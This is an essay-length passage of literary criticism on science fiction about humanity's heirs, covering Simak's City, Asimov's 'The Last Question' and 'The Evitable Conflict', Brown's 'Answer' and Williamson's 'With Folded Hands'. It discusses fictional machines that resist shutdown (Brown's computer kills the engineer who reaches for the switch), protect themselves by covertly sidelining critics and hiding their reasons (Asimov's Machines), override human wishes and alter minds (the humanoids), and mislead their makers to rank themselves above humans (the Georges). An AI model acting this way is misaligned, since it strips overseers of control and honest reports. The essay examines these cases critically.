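The dog editor's notes were written long after the last of these events, and they are mostly wrong. When families tell the tales by the fire, the puppies ask what a man, a city or a war is, and nobody can answer them. Most dog scholars agree with the historian Bounce that humans never existed. Patheos, a website about religion, quotes his explanation that less enlightened ancestors invented man because they needed a first cause. The scholars also reject space travel, because dogs believe the stars are lights hanging in the sky.

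The dogs' most revealing mistake is their belief that dogs invented robots. They argue that a robot does precisely those things a dog can't do for itself, so dogs must have made robots for that purpose. Kelly compares this to the creationist belief that the universe exists for the sake of humans. The dogs argue carefully from the available evidence, and their argument would convince most people who didn't know about the Websters.

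Archaeologists may have found no human ruins because they are digging on a planet where humans never lived. The eighth tale ends with the dogs leaving for another world, and the editor may live there.

The dogs have kept almost no facts about humanity. They do not know who gave them speech, who built their robots, or who first told them not to kill, but they still behave as humans taught them to.

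In "Epilog," Jenkins has stayed behind at Webster House with only mice for company, in a patch of meadow that the ants for some reason never built over. One day he notices a crack in the wall around him and goes through it. Simak Bibliography's *Epilog* says he finds that the ants have all gone and that their enormous building contains anthills, each topped with a sculpture of a kicking foot.

The ants kept an accurate memory of Joe's kick for thousands of years, but they seem to have put up no monument to the winter when he kept them warm. Simak never shows an ant's thoughts, so the reader cannot tell whether the foot stands for a god, a warning or a grudge. Joe and the Websters each gave an animal a chance at civilisation, but only the Websters were fond of theirs. The contrast suggests that an heir may take its values less from what its makers give it than from how they treat it.

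The frame limits how innocent the dogs can be, because "The Simple Way" is one of the tales they tell. Jenkins kept the method of poisoning ants secret from Homer, but every puppy who hears the tale hears Jon Webster explain it. Simak probably did not plan this, because he wrote the frame after publishing the tale. The editor doesn't mention any dog being influenced by the explanation.

### Better people, or sheltered ones

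Many years later, in remarks that Silverberg quotes, Simak said he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". He said it was also a kind of wish fulfilment, in which he created a world he thought there ought to be. He gave the dogs and robots the kindness and courage he would have liked in his neighbours, and said they had to be dogs and robots because "people were not that kind of folks".

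This explains the later tales better than the earlier ones. Simak submitted "Desertion" in July 1943, before any other story in the series, and it has no war in it. Vredenburgh reports that Silverberg elsewhere connected it with news of the Holocaust. That may be right about Simak's mood, but a reader could not guess it from the story. The brotherhood of animals does not appear until 1946. Kelly's impression is that Simak kept adding new ideas, sometimes to escape a difficulty left by the previous story. If so, he worked out what he was protesting against as he went along.

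Simak's remark about people is also hard to reconcile with his plot. The humans who leave for Jupiter are "that kind of folks", at least in that they don't kill, and they leave at what may be the best moment in their history.

Silverberg calls the book "an excursion into misanthropy", though a quiet one by a kind man. Sýkora and Gerry Canavan both find something more hopeful in it. Sýkora argues that Simak doubts whether humans can live up to their ideals but lets the dogs fulfil them. In *After Humanity* (2016), Canavan reads *City* alongside Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985), in which humans evolve into small-brained creatures like sea lions. He asks whether humanistic values can survive the certainty that humans will die out, and he finds "submerged humanisms" in both novels beneath their hostility to humans and their gloom about the cosmos.

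The dogs in *City* live by a human commandment, and a human gave up his species' future on Earth to keep it. The characters who inherit it think they made it up, as people often do with the morals their parents taught them. Even if this counts as a failure for humans, they succeeded in passing on the commandment.

The less comfortable reading centres on Jenkins. According to a description on BookWyrm, a site for readers, the dogs are "bred not to kill" and Jenkins stays on to keep them from learning how. He passes on the commandment and the affection but withholds the history, the weapons and the humans themselves. On this reading, the dogs behave better than humans only because Jenkins, who admired one side of humanity, has spent thousands of years hiding the other side from them.

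Jenkins has not asked the dogs about it, either. Parents also keep things from children, but they usually expect the children to find out eventually, and Jenkins shows no sign of planning for that. In his defence, he has seen what humans did with their knowledge, and the one time he let humans grow up among dogs, one of the humans made a bow and arrow.

The case for sheltering is strongest where the ants are concerned and weaker elsewhere. The dogs of "Aesop" know what killing is, since they run a police force to prevent it. They also started the brotherhood without instructions. Jon Webster found it already under way and saw that it led in a direction humans had never taken. No one at Webster House had told the dogs that wolves and rabbits were their responsibility, so they seem to have understood the purpose of the commandment well enough to apply it to cases it didn't cover. The keepers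 of the gardens in "Twilight" could not have done this.

"Epilog" adds some support, if we can fairly interpret the book through a story Simak wrote twenty years later. Jenkins did not go with the dogs when they emigrated, so the editor and his colleagues must be living without him, yet they still have to guess what a war was. Whatever Jenkins did to start them off, they have kept it up by themselves for a long time.

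On balance, the dogs probably do hold the value rather than merely follow a rule that a robot gave them. But Ower's objection applies even if they hold it sincerely. They share a universe with cobblies and ants, and they deal with anything dangerous by moving to another world. This works only as long as there are empty worlds they can reach, and they reach them by a method of travel that Jenkins got from a predator. An heir can keep the best of human values and still not last. Simak seems to have thought this better than surviving by killing, since he lets the dogs lose the Earth and never suggests that they should have used the poison.

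### Robots without anyone to serve

The robots in *City* are heirs to humanity too. When people went to Jupiter they left most of their robots behind, and these wild robots take after their makers, working rationally and building starships. At the end of "Epilog" one of them, Andrew, lands near Webster House and tells Jenkins that there are other worlds with life on them and work to be done. Jenkins goes with him, though he is sorry to leave the house. The robots thus inherit the human interest in exploring and the dogs inherit the gentleness, while the human persons themselves continue as Lopers, to whatever extent they survive the converter. Kenlin passed on a single trait, but Simak divides several among the heirs. Perhaps only Jenkins has them all, because he has spent so long in human company that he is nearly human.

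Simak returned to such robots in *A Choice of Gods* (1972). In 2135 almost everyone on Earth vanishes overnight, and nobody can discover why. A few people remain, including one household and a band of Native Americans, along with many robots. The remaining people begin to age more slowly than normal. Over several thousand years most of them lose interest in machinery, and some learn to travel to the stars with their minds.

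The robots have to find something to do. Some continue as servants. Others have settled in a monastery to study Christianity, which the humans have dropped, and they worry about whether a robot should practise a faith meant for beings with souls. A third group has built an enormous machine, called the Project, which communicates with an intelligence at the centre of the galaxy.

The monks are a harder case than the dogs, who live by their commandment with complete confidence even though they have forgotten where it came from. The monks know exactly where their religion came from and have carefully preserved its texts, but they can't tell whether it was ever meant for them. They are faithful custodians and may also be believers, but no human is interested enough to settle the question for them.

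The vanished billions are alive on distant planets, where someone or something put them, and they have carried on with technology much as before. When they locate the Earth and prepare to return, the people and robots living there are dismayed. The Project passes on a message from the intelligence at the galaxy's centre that the newcomers are to leave the planet alone. In *City*, Jon Webster and Jenkins had to shut humans away or remove them to give the heirs a chance. Here a much greater power keeps the returning humans away, and it protects humans as well as robots.

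## Asimov's "The Last Question": humanity merged into a computer

Simak's heirs do best when somebody keeps humans away from them. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", humans and their computers instead grow closer for ten trillion years, until every human mind has joined the machine, the universe is dead, and only the machine remains. The story took up about ten pages of the November 1956 issue of Science Fiction Quarterly. It has seven scenes, and in each of the first six somebody asks a computer the same question.

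### A five-dollar bet

The first scene takes place on 21 May 2061. A week earlier, Earth switched from coal and uranium to sunlight, which a station one mile across collects and beams down. Multivac, a computer with miles of flashing panels, worked out how. Two of its attendants, Adell and Lupov, have slipped away from the celebrations and are drinking in the underground chambers that hold part of the machine.

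People still look after Multivac at this stage, but only superficially. The two men feed it data and translate questions into its symbols, and they have just a vague idea of how it works. Multivac adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do that quickly enough.

Adell says that humanity now has all the energy it will ever need. Lupov replies that the Sun will die, and that moving to another star would be like sheltering from the rain under a tree and planning to go to the next one when the first gets wet through, because all the stars will go out eventually. He bets five dollars that nobody can do anything about it, and Adell, who is drunk, asks the computer Multivac. Its teletype prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". By morning both men have hangovers and have forgotten the conversation.

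### Why the stars run down

Asimov words Adell's question in two ways: whether mankind will ever be able to make the Sun young again after it has died, without using energy, and how to massively decrease the net entropy of the universe.

Entropy measures how many ways the small parts of something could be arranged while the whole still looked the same. The formula, which comes from the work of the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is

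S = k ln W

where S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a very small constant that converts the count into the units physicists use for heat and temperature.

Four gas molecules in a box show how this works. Each can be in the left or right half, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Only one has all four on the left, so W is 1 and the entropy, k ln 1, is zero. Six arrangements have two molecules on each side, which gives an entropy of k ln 6, or about 1.8k. As the molecules move around, they will be evenly split six-sixteenths of the time and all on the left one-sixteenth of the time.

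With four molecules, entropy often falls by chance. With a hundred, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all on the left. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so nobody will ever see the air in a room gather at one end. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. No force prevents a decrease, but the law holds because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber the others.

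The words "net" and "massively" in Adell's question therefore matter, because a local or tiny decrease in entropy could not restart a star. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents, but it warms the kitchen and raises the total. Tiny decreases in the total also happen by chance, as with the four molecules.

A star is a concentrated store of energy in cold space, and it shines until that energy has spread out thinly. The total amount of energy never changes, so Asimov's characters are not quite right when they talk as if it gets used up. The difference between hot places and cold ones is what runs out, and every living thing and every machine depends on such differences. According to StarTalk (2016), the website of a science talk show, after even the black holes have evaporated, only electrons and photons will remain, too far apart to affect one another. Physicists call this the heat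 death of the universe.

The problem in the story is real, though Asimov's dates are rough. In the magazine version the Sun has another twenty billion years, and in later printings it has ten. Astronomers now expect about five.

### More people and better computers

In the second scene, Jerrodd is moving with his wife and two small daughters to the planet X-23, which already has a million people. He expects it to be overcrowded by the time his great-grandchildren grow up. Every family ship has its own computer, a metal rod called a Microvac that runs the length of the hull and does all the navigation. Jerrodd knows almost nothing about it, and nobody on board maintains it.

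When he mentions that the stars will run down, one of the girls howls and tells him not to let them. He asks the Microvac how to turn the stars back on, has it print the answer, and tells his daughters that the computer "will take care of everything when the time comes". He rereads the slip, which has the same five words that Adell and Lupov saw, and then destroys it.

About twenty thousand years after Adell's bet, people live forever. VJ-23X and MQ-17J look to be in their early twenties, although one is 223 and the other a little under 200. They consult the Galactic AC through a two-inch cube that MQ-17J carries in his pocket. The computer is a thousand feet across and occupies its own small world, which MQ-17J hopes to visit someday. Asimov mentions no attendants. When they ask whether entropy can be reversed, the computer gives the same answer as before, now in a thin and beautiful voice.

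The two men are preparing a report on overcrowding. The population doubles every ten years, and the Galaxy will be full in five. MQ-17J calculates that humanity will then fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years, and the known universe in ten thousand.

His first figure is right, because a hundred years is ten doublings and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the next thousandfold increase also takes a hundred years, so humanity would fill a million galaxies after about 200 years. A thousand years would be enough to fill more than 10³⁰ galaxies, and VJ-23X has just said that there are a hundred billion or so. At this rate humanity would fill all of them in about 365 years.

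MQ-17J is the more pessimistic of the two and wants to alarm the Galactic Council, yet he gives it about twenty-seven times as long as it really has. This is probably a slip by Asimov. Later printings correct the age of the Sun but not these figures for the galaxies. The mistake doesn't hurt the plot, because the correct numbers would strengthen MQ-17J's case.

By the fourth scene, people have mostly left their bodies behind on the planets and travel through space as minds. Two of them, Zee Prime and Dee Sub Wun, meet by chance and wonder which galaxy humans came from. They ask the Universal AC, which can hear them anywhere. One man who got close enough to sense it found only a faint globe two feet across, because the rest is in hyperspace. Humans stopped helping to build it long ago. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more collecting the data for a better one, and its successor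 then absorbs its knowledge and individuality.

The original galaxy looks like any other, and the Sun is now a white dwarf. Zee Prime asks in alarm whether the people there died, and the computer tells him that they had a new world in time, as always happens in such cases. He still does not want the stars to die, even in billions of years, because when they do, his body will die and so will he. He asks how to keep the stars from dying. The computer's answer begins "THERE IS AS YET INSUFFICIENT DATA", and this is the first time any of the computers has said "as yet". Zee Prime goes away unhappy and starts to gather hydrogen for a small star of his own.

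### What the merger costs

By the fifth scene, people no longer have individual names. A trillion trillion trillion bodies lie resting while perfect automatons care for them, and their minds have merged into a single being called Man. The Cosmic AC now exists entirely in hyperspace, in a material that is neither matter nor energy, and directs Man in conserving the remaining energy. Man asks the question again. The computer says that it and its predecessors have worked on the problem for a hundred billion years, and promises to continue.

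Humanity merges with the computer, AC, in the sixth scene, after the stars have died. The minds join AC one at a time. The last one pauses to look at the darkness, asks whether this is the end, gets the same answer as before, and joins.

Asimov says very little about what happens to the people who merge with AC. Each body loses its mental identity "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain." He does not say whether AC keeps anyone's memories, or what the gain is. The word "somehow" suggests that the narrator can't explain the gain.

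The narrator's claim that the minds gain by merging is hard to check, because none of them reports back. In *City*, Fowler could return from being a Loper and tell people about it. The children who join a larger mind in Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) at least leave parents behind, but in "The Last Question" everybody merges. The best evidence that the minds gain anything is Zee Prime's fear that he would die when the energy ran out, since his mind depended on his body. AC depends on neither matter nor energy. The last mind would have died if it had not joined AC, and almost anything would be a gain compared with death.

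Humanity may have lost more between the fourth scene and the fifth than it did by merging with AC. Zee Prime has moods, dislikes certain places, and can leave a conversation. Man does none of this and talks things over only with himself. If the minds in Man were already indistinguishable, as Asimov writes, it is not clear what identity they still had to lose when they joined AC, or how they could join one by one. Asimov treats the merger with AC solemnly, but the earlier merger into Man happens between scenes, and no one remarks on it.

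Cooperman, in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, takes a darker view of the process. She borrows from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that ideology gives people an imaginary picture of the real conditions they live in. She treats the computer as a symbol of ideology and argues that people sink deeper into it as their bodies decay. Her best evidence is that human names become more mechanical, from Jerrodd's numbered daughters to VJ-23X, while communication with the computer moves from symbols to speech to thought, so that less and less separates people from the machine.

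But Cooperman is wrong to blame the computer's use of resources for the eventual destruction of all material life, because the stars would have died whatever anyone did, and the Cosmic AC helped people put off the end. Her argument about dependence is stronger. Adell and Lupov knew roughly how Multivac was put together, but nobody after them knows even that much about the later computers. Unlike the governing Machines of Asimov's earlier robot stories, none of these computers takes charge of human affairs, but people still become unable to live without them.

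### AC alone

In the last scene, matter, energy, space and time have ended. AC has answered every question ever put to it except how to reverse entropy. It has no more data to collect, so it compares what it has in every possible way and eventually finds the answer. No one is left to tell, so AC decides to answer by demonstration. It thinks carefully about how to do this, then says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" and there is light.

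Matter and energy cease to exist in the story, but a real heat death would only spread them out. Asimov never describes how AC reverses entropy, and no known process could do it.

Still, one old idea comes fairly close. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being who watches gas molecules and opens a door only for the fast ones, separating hot from cold and lowering entropy through knowledge alone. Physicists now generally think this fails because the being must eventually clear its memory, which produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed. AC knows everything about the universe and keeps its memory outside it, in hyperspace. If hyperspace existed, it might be the right place for such a being to work, though Asimov does not make this argument.

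The most charitable explanation for what AC does is that it is serving humans. Jerrodd's daughter begged him not to let the stars run down, and he comforted her with the lie that the Microvac would take care of everything. Ten trillion years later, its distant successor does so. The Universal AC's answer about the Sun also shows that someone, presumably the computer, had been moving people to safety whenever a star died.

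None of those people is around to benefit. Zee Prime wanted to go on living among the stars, not to have new ones made without him. If he survives inside AC, he gets his wish, but that again depends on the unexplained "somehow". Asimov deals with the absence of any humans in two words, "No matter", even though AC has just lost everyone it served.

AC may instead be finishing a job. Asimov nearly says so when he writes that AC exists only for the sake of the last question and cannot "release his consciousness" until it has answered. The globes in Campbell's "Night" also had one problem left, but they hoped never to solve it.

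But a machine that only had to find an answer could have stopped when it found one. Adell asked how to decrease entropy, not for anyone to do it. AC could no longer print the answer for somebody to read, but a demonstration needs an audience as much as an explanation does. Reversing entropy goes beyond AC's instructions, so the instructions can't be why AC does it.

The ending echoes the Bible. AC broods over Chaos, things "come to pass", and AC's final words are the first words God speaks in Genesis. In the magazine, the words "THE BEGINNING" follow the last line, where a reader would expect "The End". They are missing from later printings and may have been the editor's idea. Since Genesis describes the creation of our own world, readers may infer that AC has just made the universe in which Adell and Lupov will someday have their drink. Asimov gives no other sign that history will repeat,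 and he doesn't explain where the first computer would have come from.

Unlike the God of Genesis, AC is indebted to humans. Cooperman points out that a story purely about ideology would end with the computer in complete control of humanity, whereas here humans give AC the power to create by supplying the question, which a man first asks in order to win five dollars.

Of these explanations, the story most directly supports the one that AC is finishing its job. But that doesn't explain why AC creates a new universe, which only makes sense if it also cares about the question's purpose. Unlike the harbour machines with the lamp in the cellar, which followed their orders but forgot the ships, AC also does what the people who gave the order had hoped for. The story never makes AC choose between the order and its purpose, so a reader can't tell which it would have put first.

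Who wins the bet between Adell and Lupov depends on how a reader understands the merger. Adell's first wording asked whether *mankind* would ever restore the Sun. If AC is what mankind became, then mankind more or less did so and Adell wins the five dollars, but not if AC is a machine that took in the last humans as they were dying. The second wording leaves mankind out, so AC settles it under either interpretation. Asimov presents the two questions as the same, though an heir story usually depends on the difference between them.

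Either way, AC has kept a human aim, which counts as value continuity, though how much else it has kept is unknown. Trillions of trillions of people merged into AC, with all their attachments and quarrels, but the only sign of them in the final scene is that someone still cares about the stars. Campbell's Kenlin deliberately gave his machines one human trait, whereas AC could have received them all.

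### Brown's "Answer"

Two years earlier, Fredric Brown had written a much shorter story about a computer that becomes a god. According to Telltale Books' *Answer*, the story first appeared in his collection *Angels and Spaceships* in September 1954.

In Brown's *Answer*, engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one. As trillions of people watch, Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold and throws the switch. His colleague Dwar Reyn then asks the machine whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. "Yes, *now* there is a God," it replies immediately. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

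In an afterword to a reprint of Brown's "Answer", the editor Jim Baen recalls reading it some years after "The Last Question" and at first thinking it was the same story. He then decided it was a completely different story with the same plot. The plots differ more than he suggests. Brown's people connect their machines to one another but remain separate from them, so they can still fear the result and try to shut it down. Asimov's people merge with their computer, and by the end nobody is left outside to turn it off. In this report's terms, "Answer" is a small-scale revolt story whose machine inherits only its parts from humans.

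The two computers also differ in how they treat a question. Brown's answers at once and presents itself as the answer, while Asimov's admits six times that it does not know. Each time somebody shrugs, worries or changes the subject, and nothing bad happens. A machine that can say it lacks the data is probably easier to trust than one that never hesitates, but Asimov's humans never test that trust. By Zee Prime's time they could not have switched the computer off, because they did not know what most of it was made of. The story ends happily because AC is benevolent. Brown's computer is not, and it kills the engineer who tries to switch it off.

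### Asimov's favourite

In a headnote to a reprint of "The Last Question", Asimov calls it "by far my favorite story of all those I have written." He says he set out to tell several trillion years of human history in a short story, and also took on a second task, which he refuses to name in case it spoils the ending. He presumably means ending a story about physics with the opening of Genesis.

Asimov liked the story best partly because it gave him so little trouble. In a passage quoted in Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov's Favorite Story "The Last Question" Read by Leonard Nimoy* (2015), he explains that the idea came to him all at once and that the story was then easy to write. He did not rank it so highly at first. Flashbak's *The Last Question* credits a 1966 planetarium show at Michigan State University, read by Nimoy, with first making Asimov think of it as his best short story. A planetarium,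 unlike a magazine, can darken the room before the last line.

Asimov also enjoyed how readers remembered the story. They would ask him about a story whose title they had forgotten and which they thought might be his, but they always remembered the ending. This happened so often that he once told someone the title before hearing the plot. Like the dogs in *City*, these readers had kept what they were given but forgotten who gave it to them. Asimov wrote that he was satisfied for the idea to drown out everything else.

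## Machines that govern humans for their own good

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published six years before "The Last Question", four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and people do as the Machines advise. The Machines are guardians, unlike the computers in "The Last Question", which never tell anyone what to do. Humans no longer make the decisions that shape their future, though they have not died out, moved to Jupiter or merged with anything.

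Benevolence is easier to test in these stories than in the earlier ones, because the machines govern living people. AC seems benevolent partly because nobody is left to complain about it. A guardian that wants the best for the people it governs has to respond when they disagree with it about what is best.

### The Three Laws

Asimov's robots, including the Machines, obey the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov worked out the laws with John W. Campbell in 1940, according to the information technology consultant Roger Clarke, and first listed them in the story "Runaround" in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

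The First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction causes most of the problems. Nearly everything people do carries some risk of harm, which a capable robot could often prevent, so a robot that took the law literally would forbid mountaineering and probably childbirth. Ordering it not to interfere would not help, because the Laws rank obedience below human safety.

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) presents a small case of machines overriding humans for their own good. Men at a research base in space sometimes have to work briefly near weak radiation, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The base acquires some robots that are still forbidden to injure anyone but don't have to prevent harm, and one of these causes different trouble.

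### Williamson's humanoids

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding* in July 1947, robots apply their duty to protect people literally and everywhere. Underhill sells mechanicals, bulky robots that follow simple instructions, in a small town called Two Rivers. On his way home, he passes a new shop run by small black robots that are far better than anything he stocks. They call themselves humanoids, work for free, and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm".

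Underhill's wife, Aurora, has taken in a sick old man named Sledge. Underhill is sure Sledge can't pay the rent, but according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, he is softhearted and lets him stay.

Within a day the humanoids are all over town. They replace the police officers and the bank tellers, and they put Underhill out of business. Soon they forbid anything that might be dangerous, and they watch everyone closely to enforce this. They do not allow suicide either. When people resist, the humanoids take them away and operate on their brains, which leaves them content.

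Sledge, it turns out, invented the humanoids. Sixty years earlier, on the planet Wing IV, he discovered a force called rhodomagnetics, which led to a war that destroyed his world. He then designed the humanoids to help people, and made sure that nobody could exploit them as people had exploited his discovery. Now he is fleeing them. He and Underhill try and fail to stop them with a rhodomagnetic beam aimed at Wing IV. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who afterward has no memory of his old life and says he is happy. They then drive Underhill home, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

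In his essay *Jack Williamson*, the novelist David Brin finds the story chilling because our creations betray us by "doing exactly what they had been told". The humanoids do follow the order to guard people, but they follow the order to obey them less faithfully, since no one in Two Rivers can tell a humanoid to go away. Whenever duties in the Prime Directive conflict, the humanoids put guarding people first.

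This looks like the case of the harbour lamp that machines moved into a cellar. People want to be safe so that they can get on with their lives, but the humanoids keep them safe by stopping them from doing so. The humanoids are more observant than those machines. They notice when people are miserable and try to cure it, but unfortunately by removing the wish that made them miserable.

The humanoids would easily count as benevolent if benevolence only meant making people content in the end, but Sledge's word is weak evidence of their benevolence. Unlike Fowler in *City*, he cannot compare his new life with his old one, because he has forgotten it. When he could still compare them, he was trying to destroy the humanoids.

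Sledge made his worst mistake out of caution. A badly worded directive would have done limited damage if he could have changed it, but he had deliberately prevented anyone from interfering. It is hard to blame him after a war that killed his planet. Still, the surviving humans cannot overrule the humanoids, and by that test the humanoids have already inherited the future.

### What Williamson meant

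In a 1991 interview quoted by Galaxy Press, Williamson recalled writing the story just after the Second World War, under the shadow of the atomic bomb. He felt that inventions made with the best intentions "might have disastrous consequences in the long run." He had also been working on a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man. The fragment made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines, and he decided that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

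He recognized the source of the story's emotional force only much later. He had spent his first three years on a ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico. The place terrified his mother, and she kept him in a crib his father had built, apparently for too long. He felt frustrated by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

That explains why the humanoids are so polite. But parents expect a child to outgrow the crib, whereas the humanoids have no plan for anyone to outgrow the Prime Directive.

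Admirers of the story tend to discuss it in terms of liberty. The introduction to Tangent Online's *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* names the conflict between freedom and social control as one of his major themes. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018, and William Stoddard's appreciation for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, treats it as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's stories. Williamson may well have been answering Asimov, whose Laws had appeared in the same magazine five years earlier, though his own account of the story's origins is about the bomb, the astronaut and the crib.

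### Machines that protect humanity

If Williamson was answering Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (*Astounding*, June 1950) can be read as Asimov's reply. The story is set in 2052, when Stephen Byerley heads a global government as World Co-ordinator and each of Earth's four Regions has a Machine to plan its economy. War and famine have ended. People follow the Machines' advice voluntarily, because it works.

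But they cannot check it. Mathematicians spent years designing a brain to help them calculate a more complicated one, then used that brain to calculate the next, and produced the Machines after ten such steps.

Byerley is worried about some small mistakes. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid men off. When he asks a Machine to explain the steel surplus, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

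Byerley tours the Regions and finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which thinks the Machines are destroying human initiative. One of them, Rama Vrasayana, lost his iodine plant when the Machine allowed a more efficient one to open in the same city without warning him. Another, Francisco Villafranca, was the engineer in charge of the canal when part of it caved in. He swears that the Machine gave him one answer before the accident and a different one afterwards. Byerley decides that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and make executives swear that they don't belong to it.

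Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him that he has it backwards. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ignoring the Machines does not throw them off, because they learn how each executive disobeys and allow for it. If a steel director always makes a fifth more than the Machine tells him to, and the world needs 120,000 tons, the Machine will ask him for 100,000.
2. The Machines therefore meant these mistakes to happen.
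3. Since they work for everybody at once, the First Law has become wider for them. They may not harm *humanity*, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
4. Economic upheaval harms humanity more than anything else, and the likeliest cause of it would be the destruction of the Machines.
5. So the Machines look after themselves first, and they are quietly moving their opponents out of positions where they could do damage.

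An ordinary robot puts its own safety last. The Machines have reasoned their way to putting theirs first without breaking a Law.

The machines do as little harm as they can. Vrasayana, for example, gets a job at the new plant, though with less pay and responsibility. The machines keep their reasons secret because learning how little control humans have would make people unhappy, which is also a harm.

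Byerley protests that Calvin doesn't know any of this. She admits that she is guessing, and she told him earlier that her methods were almost useless on the Machines because they have so little personality. A Machine that was secretly doing good and one that had gone wrong might both make odd mistakes and refuse to explain them. Calvin adds that the best society for humans might be pastoral, completely urban, divided into castes or without government, and that only the Machines know which. If so, nothing the Machines did could count as evidence against them.

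Her best evidence is that so many of the victims belong to one society, which can hardly be an accident. But that suggests only that the Machines protect themselves, which may or may not benefit humanity.

Calvin isn't a neutral witness, either. In "Evidence", the story before this one in Asimov's *I, Robot*, she says she likes robots "considerably better" than human beings. She also suspects that Byerley, with whom she discusses humanity's loss of control, is a robot.

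When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, since climate, war and economic forces always decided matters. She has a point, because nobody ever voted for a drought or a slump. But people can study droughts and slumps and get better at coping with them, whereas the Machines ruin the careers of people who oppose them.

Byerley calls the situation horrible, but Calvin says it may be wonderful. In their world the alternative was an atomic war, and many people would probably give up a lot to avoid one. Madame Szegeczowska, who administers Europe, compares her Region with ancient Greece under Roman rule, saying, "It was a sort of death, but it was restful."

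In *I, Robot*, Calvin tells the whole story to an interviewer. Asimov doesn't explain why it is safe for him to know.

### A bank clerk and a canal

The two guardians would respond very differently to a bank clerk who is bored with his job and wants to blast rock for the Mexican Canal. He understands the danger and has no family to support.

In Asimov's 2052, the clerk probably goes. The canal needs workers, nobody has to take a Machine's advice, and a broken leg would hurt him without harming humanity as a whole. The change from protecting a person to protecting humanity helps him, though it may sound sinister, because the Machines have less reason to worry about him in particular. A single robot with the original First Law might well have tried to hold him back.

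In Two Rivers, a humanoid has already replaced him at the bank, and another would do the blasting. If he asks to do the blasting himself, the humanoids refuse because he might get hurt. If he keeps insisting, they operate on him so that he no longer wants to go to Mexico.

Suppose instead that he wants to manage the canal and campaign against the Machines in his spare time, which is much safer than blasting rock. The humanoids would treat a campaign against them like any other resistance. The Machines, which let him risk his life, would now damage his career, and he might die believing he was unlucky or not very good at his job.

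The Machines let people risk their own safety but not the safety of the Machines. They also don't interfere with people's minds. Villafranca has lost his position, but he can still be angry about it and knows what he saw. Most readers would prefer living under the Machines to living under the humanoids, probably rightly.

But the humanoids are more honest than the Machines. They announce their directive openly, while the Machines depend on people not finding out what they are doing. Jenkins, who kept the ant poison secret from Homer, governs more like the Machines. In these stories, neither Asimov nor Williamson imagined a guardian that both tells people what it is doing and lets them object.

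### The Machines retire

Asimov later got rid of the Machines. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a character explains that they solved an ecological crisis and then phased themselves out. They reasoned that they would harm mankind by becoming a crutch if they stayed, so the First Law required them to stop.

The Society for Humanity had been saying almost the same thing. The Machines pushed its members out of their jobs for holding an opinion that the Machines eventually adopted themselves. It is hard to imagine the humanoids changing their minds in this way, because their directive doesn't count having nothing to do as harm. The Machines gave up control when they thought humans could manage, as a parent would, but they made that decision themselves, and humans regained their say only because the Machines granted it.

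Keith Harriman, research director of the company that makes the robots, thinks the Machines were wrong to go because their departure confirmed people's fear of robots. A century later, Earth allows almost no robots, and the government has given the company two years to close down.

One public objection, a reasonable one, is that a robot must obey human orders even when they come from a child, a criminal or a well-meaning fool. In response, Harriman has designed robots that judge how far each person deserves obedience, based on intelligence, maturity, social position and other traits. His critics reply that no robot has the right to rank people. Harriman has run out of ideas, so he secretly asks the latest of these robots, George Ten, to find a way to make people accept robots.

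George Ten asks to discuss the problem with an earlier model, George Nine, and they conclude that a robot with a small enough brain would not need the Three Laws. If a robot is cheap to replace, it need not protect itself. If it does only one thing, nobody has to give it orders, and if that thing is harmless, it needs no rule against harming people. The company builds a robot bird that eats fruit flies and nothing else. The government is delighted, and Harriman expects people who get used to robot birds to accept robot men in time. He puts the two Georges in storage.

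There they hold a whispered conversation that takes a month. To obey the right humans, they must decide what a human being is. They conclude that they should obey the human most fit in mind, character and knowledge, and that the shape of the body is irrelevant. Each then names the other as the fittest reasoning individual he has met. So under the Three Laws they are human beings themselves and take priority over ordinary humans. George Ten had this in mind when he proposed the robot animals.

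The Georges intend to become humanity's heirs without revolting or breaking the Laws, by changing only whom the Laws protect. They have little evidence, since they have spent nearly all their lives inside one company and have met very few people. They also rate each other highly for character while misleading Harriman, who trusts them.

The Georges' idea that the body does not matter is harder to dismiss, since many people would agree that a mind made of metal could deserve the same consideration as one made of flesh. But this doesn't mean that the cleverest minds deserve more protection than everyone else. Harriman's company built that assumption into the Georges because it wanted robots that could tell important people from unimportant ones.

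### A robot who asks permission

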